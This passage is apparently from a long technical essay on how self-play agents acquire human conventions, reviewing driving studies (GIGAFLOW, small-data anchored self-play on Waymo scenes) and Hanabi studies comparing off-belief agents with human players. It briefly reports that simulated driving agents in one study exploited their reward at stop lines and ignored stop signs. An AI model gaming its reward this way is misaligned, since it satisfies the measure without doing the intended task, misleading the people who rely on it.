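| Collision | Loses up to 3 points, and more at high speed |
| Road edge | Loses up to 3 points for leaving the road |
| Comfort | Loses points for harsh acceleration, braking or turning |
| Lane | Loses points for driving against the lane's direction or away from its centre |
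| Speed | Gains a little for moving forward along the lane |
| Reversing | Loses a little for driving backwards |
| Stop line | Loses up to 1 point for crossing on a red light |
| Time | Loses a very small amount while moving |

Most of the weights are random. Each simulated driver receives its own set and knows only that set, so it has to cope with others whose priorities it can't see. The lane term shows how wide the range is. Apart from a very small correction, a driver going the wrong way at speed $v$ loses

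$$\alpha(1 + \beta v)$$

points per second, where $\alpha$ lies between 0.00025 and 0.025 and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the strictest weights take away 0.275 points per second, so four seconds of wrong-way driving outweigh a goal. With the most lenient weights, losing one point would take over an hour. A few drivers therefore do drive against the traffic, and the others learn to avoid them.

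The researchers also randomised much else, including vehicle sizes, the timing of traffic lights and whether the lights worked. Up to 5 per cent of drivers sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked hard for no reason. They wanted to produce a defensive driver that doesn't need other people's cooperation to stay safe. Such a driver depends less on shared conventions.

The agent beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks. On nuPlan, for example, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. In nuPlan and Waymax, the two benchmarks built from recorded traffic, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the vehicle ahead. The other cars in Waymax follow paths that people drove, but the formula still sets their speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues are therefore misleading when they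 describe some of these tests as taking place "amidst human drivers".

The agent also averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in self-play simulation, where it drove among copies of itself, all configured to drive cautiously. On a separate measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the agent scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for human recordings and 0.50 for cars that never moved. It matched people's speeds less well than most of the imitation models.

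### Whether a tuned reward is human knowledge

The agent learns without human driving data, but its designers built a good deal of knowledge about human driving into it. The clearest example is which side of the road to drive on. GIGAFLOW gives each driver the direction of its lane and penalises it for going the other way. Some training maps are mirror images, so the agent practises on both sides. It can then drive in Las Vegas or Singapore, both of which are in nuPlan, because the map supplies the lane directions. These directions also solve the problem of the two drivers with no traffic rules.

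Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic", and it is in the sense that it has no terms for how to merge, how large a gap to leave or who should go first at a junction without lights. The agents still learned to take turns where lanes merged, because of the penalty for crashing and the variety of other drivers. But the reward does have terms for lanes and stop lines, which are parts of traffic law that agents could not learn from practice alone.

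The designer must also choose how the finished agent should drive. The network takes 12 reward settings as input, and choosing one of ten values for each could convey up to $12 \log_2 10$, or about 40, bits of information about people. The researchers suggest adjusting the settings until the agent drives like an ideal recorded driver. That would use human data directly, but only to choose among driving styles the agent already has.

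Designers can put conventions into the task as well as the reward. *Pictura* (2026), a driving simulator similar to GIGAFLOW, places goals along the lanes instead of anywhere on the road, so an agent can't reach them without following a lane.

Writing such a reward is also harder than listing its terms. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The agents almost always turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without colliding. But they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate, and their benchmark scores fell short of GIGAFLOW's. A designer can add a term or change a weight to address such a fault only after noticing it, whereas recordings of human driving contain customs that nobody has thought to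 write down.

### Thirty minutes of driving in 2024

Cornelisse and Vinitsky left the road rules out of their reward so that agents would have to learn them from human data. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, and the simulator removed any car that crashed or left the road. They trained an anchor policy to imitate human driving in 200 nine-second traffic scenes, about 30 minutes in total, and trained agents by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from that policy.

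They then tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In each, the agent controlled one car, and the other cars repeated their recorded movements exactly.

| Training | Reached the goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |
| Practice with replayed traffic, with the penalty | 72.7% | 11.9% | 11.4% |

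The penalty nearly halved the collision rate but made agents leave the road more often, and one car in seven still crashed. The 93 per cent success rate and 3 per cent collision rate in the paper's abstract come from self-play in the training scenes.

*SPACeR* (2025) took the same approach further, tying self-play to a large model of human driving. It warns that agents trained only to maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the driving model had learned from all 500,000 training scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. Nobody had yet measured how much of this data such an agent needed.

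### From 10 minutes to 30 hours

Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of human data by cloning four anchors from 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes, which contain about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. From each scene they used only the movements of the Waymo car, which an expert human was driving. The 30-minute anchor therefore learned from 18,000 time steps, about as many as Carroll and colleagues recorded in each kitchen.

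Each anchor then stayed fixed while a new agent trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. An agent gained 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The anchor penalty had a weight of 0.075 throughout. The data-free agent trained the same way but without the anchor penalty.

The researchers compared these agents with SMART, a model that learns to imitate recorded traffic. The strongest version of SMART had trained on all 500,000 scenes, or 52 days of driving. In the main test, each agent drove the Waymo car in 10,000 new scenes among replayed traffic. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

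| Human driving used | Succeeded | Collided | Collided and at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART, 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

(An agent succeeded if it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.)

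With 30 minutes of human driving data, the agents' at-fault collision rate was a third of the rate without human data and less than half of SMART's. SMART was at fault in 12.5 per cent of scenes when trained on the same 30 minutes, so imitation alone can't explain the result. The anchor succeeded in only 37 per cent of scenes, so self-play supplied most of the driving skill.

More data made little further difference to at-fault collisions. The rates for 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data are all within one another's margins of error, and the published settings list a single random seed, so small differences could be due to chance in training.

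The remaining collisions were also less violent. About 50 of the data-free agent's 213 at-fault collisions changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, compared with about 1 in 62 for an anchored agent. The published average speed changes, 2.10 and 1.78 metres per second, are much closer, but the first can't be right if the percentages are, because the shares of crashes above 1, 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average of at least 2.56 metres per second for the data-free agent.

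### What the human data made worse

With 30 minutes of data, the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, while total collisions fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per cent. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the success rate hardly moved. Whether the anchored agent is the better driver depends on how much worse hitting another car is than leaving the road.

Rounding errors in the converted recordings may have caused the extra road departures. For training, the researchers had to convert each recorded movement into one of a fixed set of actions, and an agent anchored to those actions could learn the rounding errors as if they were human habits. When the researchers played the converted actions back in the simulator, the human drivers' cars left the road in 1.2 per cent of scenes, close to the rate of the anchored agents. In the 2024 study, the converted actions took cars off the road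 in more than 12 per cent of cases, and the penalty raised the off-road rate there too.

*TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving agents by self-play without demonstrations, argues more broadly that a human penalty keeps an agent close to the recorded driving and limits its exploration. But the anchored agents became far more competent than their anchors, so the penalty can't have restricted them very much. The objection is stronger when the anchor is poor, as with the 10-minute anchor, whose agent had a lower success rate than the agent trained without human data.

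That agent also had more collisions overall, in 3.9 per cent of scenes. Subtracting its at-fault collisions leaves 2.5 per cent of scenes in which the other car was at fault under the rule, compared with 0.6 per cent for the data-free agent. The anchored agents may have been hit more often because they spent longer on the road. They took 6.4 seconds on average to complete a scene, while the data-free agent took 3.8, and the simulator removes a car once it arrives. Replayed cars don't brake for a slower agent ahead, so some of these collisions would not happen with a real driver. But the fault rule is also lenient towards an agent that stops unexpectedly.

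### Learning to slow down

The agents differed most in speed. The data-free agent's position at each moment differed from the human driver's by an average of 13.3 metres along the route and 2.4 metres to the side. With the 30-minute anchor, these errors fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. Cornelisse and colleagues also saw the anchored agents keep larger gaps, cut in less and give way at intersections.

The reward explains why the data-free agent rushed. Like most reinforcement learning, the training discounts later rewards, here by 1 per cent per step of a tenth of a second. A goal reached after 3.8 seconds is worth $0.99^{38} = 0.68$ points at the start, and one reached after 6.4 seconds is worth only $0.99^{64} = 0.53$. Harsh acceleration and speeding lower the reward only if they lead to a crash.

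A designer could correct some of this without recordings, for example with a speed limit or a penalty for harsh acceleration. GIGAFLOW has a comfort penalty and a cap on speed, and in Waymax its agent drove only about 7 per cent farther than the recorded people did in the same scenes. Some of the benefit of the 30 minutes may therefore come from making up for an unusually bare reward. The published comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of learning customs such as when to give way, because it doesn't include an agent trained without human data but with a reward that encouraged it to slow down.

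### Replayed drivers do not react

Replaying recorded traffic exposes an agent to real human movements, but the recorded drivers were responding to somebody else and can't adjust to the agent as real drivers would. Suppose a driver in the recording slowed down to let the Waymo car merge. If the agent arrives two seconds earlier, the recorded driver still slows down at the original moment and may hit the agent first. If the agent arrives later, the gap may have closed.

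The test therefore rewards an agent for being where the human driver was at the time. The recorded drivers almost never collided, so an agent that follows the original path at the original pace will be safe even if it doesn't understand anyone's intentions. An anchor cloned from such driving pulls the agent towards that pace, which gives anchored agents an advantage unrelated to coordination. The drop from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent may overstate how much safer they would be among people.

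In another experiment in the study, agents practised directly with replayed traffic. They were at fault in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replay scenes, less often than any agent trained by self-play. But they collided with copies of themselves more often than the self-play agents with at least 30 minutes of data did, because they had adapted to cars that never respond.

The researchers also selected the 200 new scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each agent through them ten times. They repeated the test with cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and so at least brake for a vehicle ahead.

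| Human driving used | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, reactive traffic | Succeeded, replayed traffic | Succeeded, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

Human data helped much less when the other cars could react. Thirty minutes of data lowered the at-fault rate by 1 percentage point instead of 2.3, three hours made almost no difference, and the success rate stayed about the same except with 30 hours. This fits the suspicion that the replay test favours human timing. But the reactive cars aren't people. They follow the middle of the lane and have no customs about giving way, so an agent driving among them gains little from knowing such customs.

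In these harder scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents lose their lead over SMART on at-fault collisions, although the researchers say that they keep the same lead over both alternatives. SMART's at-fault collision rate was 2.7 per cent, about level with the agents trained on 30 minutes or 3 hours, but SMART succeeded in only 43 per cent of the scenes.

### What the data-free agent already knew

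The agent trained without human driving still learned in scenes taken from human driving. Every simulated road user started where a real one had started, and its goal was the last place the real one reached. A car that starts in the right-hand lane with a goal further along it has little reason to cross to the left. The starts and goals therefore provide information about which side of the road to drive on, and much about ordinary routes, even without the anchor. GIGAFLOW's random starts and goals provide much less, which is one reason its reward needs a lane term.

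Agents trained in up to 50,000 of these scenes, or 125 hours in total. The "30 minutes" figure covers only the driving that the anchor imitated. Starts, goals and maps are easier to collect than good demonstrations, but they are still records of where people drove.

The variety of scenes also mattered more than the anchor. With only 10 training scenes, agents were at fault in about 14 per cent of the main test's scenes, with or without the 30-minute anchor. With 50,000 scenes and the anchor, the rate was 0.7 per cent. For the data-free agent trained on 50,000 scenes, the main results give a rate of 2.1 per cent, but the study's appendix gives 0.5 to 1 per cent, which would mean human data had almost no benefit. The appendix is probably wrong, because the count of 213 collisions in 10,000 scenes agrees with the main results. It may give the rate from self-play instead.

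In the 200 harder scenes, the benefits of the anchor and of more varied training scenes partly overlapped. Among replayed cars, the 30-minute anchor lowered the at-fault rate from 29.9 to 18.0 per cent for the agent trained in 100 scenes, and from 4.1 to 2.4 per cent for the agent trained in 10,000. Among reactive cars, the agent trained in 10,000 scenes did no better with the anchor (3.5 per cent) than without it (3.2 per cent).

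No published experiment has tested both the 30-minute anchor and GIGAFLOW's reward. GIGAFLOW's agent collided in 0.43 per cent of Waymax scenes, and its designers judged only 5 of those 187 collisions to be avoidable and the agent's fault. These results can't be compared with the 2.1 per cent because GIGAFLOW's test used reactive traffic, people judged fault from videos, and the agent had trained for 50 times as many steps. But they suggest that the data-free agent in the 2026 study is far from the best that designers can build without recordings. Researchers could compare the two approaches by training agents with GIGAFLOW's reward, with and without the anchor, and having them drive in simulation among cars driven by people.

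## 2026: which human conventions agents find by themselves

The driving experiments measured how much human data changes an agent's overall results, such as its collision rate, but they didn't show which human habits the agent lacks. Those habits are easier to identify in Hanabi, because the game's rules determine exactly what a player can know. In September and October 2026, two studies used Hanabi to compare people with off-belief agents, one play at a time.

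### The risk a literal reader would see

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each play was to fail for someone who used only what the rules guarantee, namely the content of the hints and the cards in view. They then compared this prediction with what happened. If $\hat p_i$ is the literal failure probability of play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded, the convention gap over $N$ plays is

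$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

A gap of 20 percentage points means that, in every hundred plays, 20 fewer failed than the literal information predicted.

Suppose a player knows from hints that one of their cards is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 is playable. The player can see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. Eight unseen cards fit the hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of these are playable and five are not, so $\hat p = 5/8$. If a hundred such plays produced only ten failures, the gap would be $62.5 - 10 = 52.5$ points.

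This example assumes the player knows nothing about the other cards in their hand. Hints about those cards can change the count, since two cards can't both be the last red 2. The program therefore considers every hand that fits all the hints and weights each one by the number of ways the deck could have produced it.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if three conditions hold:

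1. Every order of the deck is equally likely.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information those choices produce.
3. The player decides using only the record of the game, without any outside information about the cards.

The proof uses the same cancellation as off-belief learning with a random base policy. Under the second condition, the partner's choices have the same probability for every deck that fits the record, so those decks remain equally likely and $\hat p$ is the true probability of failure. A clever player who chooses safer cards lowers the prediction and the failure rate equally.

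The second condition is strict. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour meets it. A partner who picks at random among the legal hints narrowly fails it, because the number of legal hints depends on the hand. In simulations, this small dependence produced gaps of 0.10 to 0.53 points. With partners built to meet the condition, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

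If the first and third conditions hold, a gap that stays well away from zero shows that the partner's choices revealed something beyond their literal content, but not that the players shared a convention. For example, if one player tends to hint playable cards and the other plays whatever card was last hinted, their plays will fail less often than predicted, even if neither relies on the other's habit. In one simulation, a simple program that played hinted cards reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hinted playable ones.

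A gap of zero doesn't rule out conventions either. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe always has a gap of zero, whatever its partner means by a hint. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

### The gap for people and for agents

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 two-player games from hanab.live, to an earlier experiment in which people played with artificial partners, and to five levels of off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves:

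| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an artificial partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| Off-belief, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

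Level 1 learns to read hints literally, and its gap is close to zero. The higher levels play cards that look riskier to a literal reader but lose fewer lives. People do the same. When people in the hanab.live games played a card, the one in their hand with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6 per cent of the time, about three times as often as the one they chose.

People with artificial partners played with one of three hand-written programs, drawn at random for each game. Intentional and Full chose hints by predicting the person's response. Outer also hinted playable cards when it could, but didn't consider the response. People's plays carried about the same literal risk with all three programs, between 38 and 41 per cent, but the plays failed 14.4 per cent of the time with Full, 17.6 per cent with Intentional and 34.4 per cent with Outer. It looks as if people relied on hints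 in much the same way with each program, and whether this worked depended on the program. Half the participants played no more than two games, so most had little time to learn a particular program's habits. Two participants made 53 per cent of the plays, but giving all 228 participants equal weight reduced the overall gap only to 14.6 points, and the difference between partners remained.

A larger gap does not mean better play. The people in the hanab.live games had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged fewer points per game, 18.52 compared with 24.16.

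### Common habits match, and indirect hints don't

In their follow-up, Fukushima and Puphal divided the plays into situations according to the partner's last move, what the player knew about the card, when someone had last hinted it, and where it sat in the hand. Twenty-one situations were common enough to measure both in the human games and at every agent level.

The most important convention at level 5 is playing a card straight after a colour hint to it. Such plays make up 40.4 per cent of plays at level 5 and 29.0 per cent of people's plays. The hint doesn't reveal the card's number, so a player who took it literally would expect 41.1 per cent of these plays to fail at level 5, but only 0.8 per cent do. The gap between the expected and actual failure rates is 1.0 percentage point at level 1, 40.3 at level 5 and 40.9 for people.

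To compare whole profiles, Fukushima and Puphal averaged the difference between the human gap $h(c)$ and the gap $g_k(c)$ of level $k$ over a set $C$ of situations:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} |h(c) - g_k(c)|.$$

In the situations the researchers describe as shared, this distance falls from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. It falls a further 2.4 points by level 5, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.6 to 3.5, so there may be no real improvement after level 2. The close match is less surprising because the researchers had set aside eleven other situations in which people had a larger gap than agents at every level. Some of the remaining ten also have a gap of zero by definition, because the player knows exactly what the card is. Across all 21 situations, the distance falls from 19.0 points at level 1 to 10.2 at level 2, and only slightly after that. In both sets, most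 of the reduction in distance comes from the first step away from literal reading, between levels 1 and 2.

The largest differences arise when a partner hints one card and the player immediately plays another:

| Hint to a different card | People: share of plays | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.64% | +61.3 | 0.28% | +13.7 |
| Number | 1.33% | +41.1 | 0.19% | +10.3 |

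Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the human advantage is concentrated in these indirect hints, which is true per play. But when each gap is multiplied by its share of plays, indirect hints contribute about 2.2 points to the human gap and 0.1 to level 5's, which explains less than half of the 4.5-point difference between the two gaps. Cards that someone had hinted earlier in the game contribute 6.9 points for people and 2.2 for level 5. Level 5 makes up most of that difference by playing freshly colour-hinted cards more often.

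The researchers repeated the analysis on the 1,858 two-player games released with the Hanabi challenge of 2025, none of which were in the first sample. The gaps by situation correlated at 0.97 with those in the first sample, and indirect hints again stood out, at 48.9 points for colour and 39.9 for number. But both samples come from hanab.live, so the result applies to a community that teaches conventions, and people who have never read its guides might play quite differently.

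### Which system were these players using?

Fukushima and Puphal connect the indirect plays with the finesse. The finesse usually relies on a third player, who sees that a teammate is about to play a card too early, but all the games in both studies had two players. With two players, the person who receives the colour hint usually can't see that anything is wrong and plays the hinted card. A two-player finesse is easier to give with a number hint, or with a colour hint about a card whose number the player already knows. Yet in the first sample, indirect plays followed colour hints twice as often as number hints.

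Referential Sieve, another taught system, would produce that pattern. *Intro to Referential Sieve* describes the method, which dates from August 2021 and in which a colour hint means the partner should play the card to the left of the hinted one. willflame14 publishes an extended version for two players. The first sample has about 21 recorded plays per game, so if half the plays in a Referential Sieve game were indirect colour plays, about 22 of the 425 games would account for every such play in the sample.

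The second sample somewhat supports this suspicion. Plays of unhinted cards after a hint to another card occurred 286 times in the 425 games of the first sample and 229 times in 1,752 games of the second, about a fifth as often per game. Fukushima and Puphal attribute this scarcity to the second collection leaving out low-scoring games. But about four-fifths of the first sample would have passed the same score limit, so that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The second sample still has a clear excess for both kinds of hint, so finesses or something like them probably account for part of it. Neither study reports whether the played card was the newest unhinted one or the neighbour of the hinted one, which would help separate the two systems.

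### What happens when agents lose a convention

A large gap might suggest that a team depends heavily on a convention. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by blocking some of level 5's plays. Whenever the agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, the program made it take the next best action instead. Every version of the agent played the same 1,000 decks. As a control, other versions lost the same number of plays at random, since any interference can lower the score.

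When neither player could play a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents made many of the blocked plays a turn later, and the hint kept its meaning. When the agents could never play a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

The researchers also blocked the eight situations that contributed most to the gap. The most damaging single block lowered the score by 0.39 points, but an equal number of random blocks lowered it by 0.27, so little of the loss was due to the convention itself. The losses from blocking the eight one at a time add up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. The agents evidently have several ways to use the same information, and lose the most points when all of them are blocked. They might recover some of the loss if they were retrained under the new restrictions.

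The experiment couldn't cover indirect hints, because the agents hardly ever respond to them. But it does give a reason not to treat the 61-point gap as a measure of what an agent loses by not understanding these hints. A person whose partner ignores an indirect hint may still be able to hint the missing card directly on the next turn by using another token.

### More levels of the same reasoning don't close the gap

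People might be further along the same path as the agents, reasoning through more levels about what a partner means. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal tried to reproduce the human profile as a mixture of the five agent levels:

$$h(c) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k\, g_k(c), \qquad w_k = \frac{\tau^k/k!}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tau^j/j!}.$$

A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the higher levels. If depth of reasoning were the difference, some value of $\tau$ should fit the human profile well. In all 2,000 random resamplings of the games, the best fit was at the largest value the researchers allowed, and the model explained only 10 per cent of the variation.

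They then added a constant for the situations where people had exceeded every level. The constant was 14.3 points, and it raised the explained variation to 58 per cent. An improvement was expected, because they applied the constant only where people were already known to exceed every level. The failure of the first model is more informative. In this finer division, people exceeded every agent level in 16 of 20 situations, and a mixture of the levels cannot be higher than the highest of them.

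In some of those 16 situations, the agents' gap is still rising at level 5, so level 6 or 7 agents might catch up with people. For indirect hints, the gap stays low at every level. Experiments in behavioural economics usually find that people reason through one to three levels, and a player who has learned a rule from a guide can use somebody else's reasoning without repeating it. The results therefore don't mean that people reason through six or more levels during a game.

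### Three ways to settle on a convention

These results suggest sorting human habits by what someone would need in order to arrive at them:

- **Fixed by payoffs.** The rules make one way of acting better than the alternatives, as when Hanabi players protect a 5, because each colour has only one. Strictly, these are not conventions, since nothing else would have served as well.
- **Reachable by a specified course of reasoning.** Other habits would have worked as well, but everyone who starts from the same assumptions and takes the same steps arrives at this one.
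- **Arbitrary among equals.** No reasoning about the task can favour one option, so an agent needs information about the people it will meet.

Symmetry gives a test for the last category. If symmetries of the task can turn $n$ conventions into one another, a procedure that uses only information about the task can't distinguish them, so it chooses the local convention with probability at most $1/n$.

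The middle category depends on which reasoning procedure is specified. In the lever game, Other-Play leads to the unique lever worth 0.9 points, while off-belief learning avoids it. A procedure that always gives the same answer therefore helps agents coordinate with people only if people also reach that answer, by the same steps or by others.

Which side of the road to drive on is the clearest example of an arbitrary convention, since drivers would do just as well if the whole country were mirrored. Once the side is settled, drivers can work out other habits from it. For example, those who keep left go clockwise around a roundabout, because going the other way would put them in front of oncoming cars.

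Which way to walk in Overcooked depends partly on payoffs, since a cook should take the shorter way round the kitchen if it is clear. But in Coordination Ring, both ways from the onions to the pots are equally long, so the choice is arbitrary, as the disagreement among CEC agents suggested. A wrong guess there does less harm than on the road.

Agents can arrive at the habit of playing a freshly hinted card by reasoning. Payoffs alone don't determine this habit, because some self-play agents used colour hints to mean "discard" and still scored well with themselves. Off-belief agents find it by building on the literal meanings of hints. The habit becomes a liability when a level-5 agent plays with a level-1 agent, which chooses hints as if its partner will read nothing extra into them. The level-5 agent's plays straight after a colour hint fail 13.3 per cent of the time instead of about 1 per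 cent, and the pair scores less than two level-1 agents.

People may arrive at the habit by the same reasoning, or bring it from conversation, where pointing something out usually means it is worth acting on. The experiment with hand-written partners suggests that people don't need to be taught a system to have this habit, although some participants may already have known one.

### Rules about card order

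H-Group began in February 2016. Its guide for new players, *The Beginner's Guide*, takes about an hour and compares joining a game without it to searching for one another in a dark room. Under the rules in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, a hint that touches several cards is normally about only one of them. If it touches the oldest card that nobody has hinted before, which is the next to be discarded, the hint is about that card. Otherwise it is about the newest card touched.

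Some of this follows from the timing of hints. As Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* explains, if an older card had been the playable one, a teammate would probably have hinted it earlier, so the team must have been waiting for the card the player just drew. The rule can be deduced this way once players share the habit of hinting playable cards as soon as they can. Because the deduction depends on that habit, one player in the forum thread *Is deduction important in BGA Hanabi?* goes too far in insisting that the rule is "pure deduction" and not a convention at all. Agents seem to find something similar by themselves. In off-belief levels 2 and 3, whether a card is the newest in the hand separates large gaps from small ones better than any other feature.

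Other order rules have workable rivals:

| | H-Group | Referential Sieve |
|---|---|---|
| Card to discard by default | Oldest unhinted card | Newest card |
| Colour hint | Usually play or save one of the hinted cards | Play the card to the left of a hinted one |
| Number hint | Usually play or save one of the hinted cards | Discard the card to the right of a hinted one |

The two systems have opposite discard rules, and both make sense. An old card that teammates have repeatedly passed over is probably not urgent, which is a reason to discard it. *Intro to Referential Sieve* favors checking each new card as it arrives, so that useless ones rarely stay in the hand. The two 2026 studies measured only plays, so they don't show which rule off-belief agents tend to follow when they discard.

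H-Group's advanced signals look even more arbitrary. One kind of unusual hint means the next player should play their second unhinted card, another means the third, and another the fourth. Swapping the meanings of the last two would probably work about as well. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, reports that the group requires its strategies to be "intuitive and easy to remember", and that learning them usually felt sensible. Each rule may well seem sensible once someone has explained it, but that doesn't mean a person would have predicted it.

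### Are indirect hints arbitrary?

The finesse shows how several kinds of convention can combine in one move. In the example from H-Group's *The Finesse*, the red stack has reached 2 when Alice hints red to Cathy, whose red card is a 4. Bob reasons as follows:

1. A hint like this promises that the card is playable.
2. The red 4 isn't playable, because the red 3 is missing.
3. If Alice hasn't made a mistake, somebody must hold the red 3.
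4. Bob can't see it in anyone's hand, so it must be in his own.
5. None of his cards has been hinted, so he plays the leftmost one.

Three findings support calling this convention arbitrary. The agents get steadily better at interpreting other hints, but their gap for indirect ones stays low at all five levels. The clone trained on 1,700 human games didn't learn the convention either. The people who use indirect hints successfully come from a community that teaches them.

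None of this shows that the habit can't be worked out. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners expect a speaker to be cooperative, so when a remark seems pointless or out of place, they look for an assumption that would make it reasonable. Steps 1 to 4 are an inference of this kind. Alice's hint looks like a mistake unless Bob holds the red 3.

Rational speech act theory, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's idea into a calculation. A literal listener $L_0$ rules out only the possibilities that contradict a message. A speaker $S_1$ chooses messages that would be useful to that listener, and a pragmatic listener $L_1$ works backwards from the speaker's choice. If $w$ is a possible hand and $u$ a hint,

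$$S_1(u \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\alpha\, U(u, w)\right), \qquad L_1(w \mid u) \propto P(w)\, S_1(u \mid w),$$

where $U(u, w)$ is the hint's usefulness to the literal listener and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the most useful one.

This closely resembles the step from level 1 to level 2 in off-belief learning, and it faces the same obstacle. In the human games, when players played an unhinted card just after a colour hint to another card, the play had a 69.6 per cent chance of failing if hints were taken literally, but only 5.7 per cent of these plays failed. If all these plays had been alike, the odds that the unhinted card was playable would have risen from 0.44 to 16.5. For one hint to justify that rise, a partner must be about 38 times as likely to give it when the unhinted card is playable as when it isn't. But a partner who expects hints to be taken literally has little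 reason to choose one based on a card it doesn't identify. The ratio therefore starts close to 1, so the player receiving the hint learns almost nothing about the unhinted card, and the next partner has no reason to try such a hint.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a hierarchy built on a fixed base policy may be unable to express an indirect hint. That seems too strong, because each level takes the previous one as its base and forms beliefs about the whole hand, so it could learn such a hint if the previous level gave it. More likely, no level has a reason to be the first to use the hint. Bob gets around this by treating the rule in step 1 as a promise and assuming that an apparent breach is deliberate. In off-belief learning, players don't consider why a partner would break an established habit. An agent that did might find the finesse without any human games, though nobody has shown this.

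A little evidence suggests that people can arrive at the Finesse without H-Group's guides. Chen recalls playing Hanabi at a mathematics summer camp with "some form of a Finesse-type blind play" before learning the group's system. Chen doesn't say where the idea came from, and another camper may have brought it from elsewhere. A better test would put newcomers in Bob's position and record whether they play an unhinted card, and which one.

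Steps 1 to 4 don't tell Bob where the red 3 is, so step 5 is a separate problem. The argument from timing favours a recently drawn card, because Alice would have acted sooner if Bob had held the 3 for long, but she may have had more urgent things to do. If the argument fails and all five of Bob's cards are unhinted, he has a one-in-five chance of picking the right card. He lacks at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of information about his partners, which H-Group's guide supplies with the word "leftmost".
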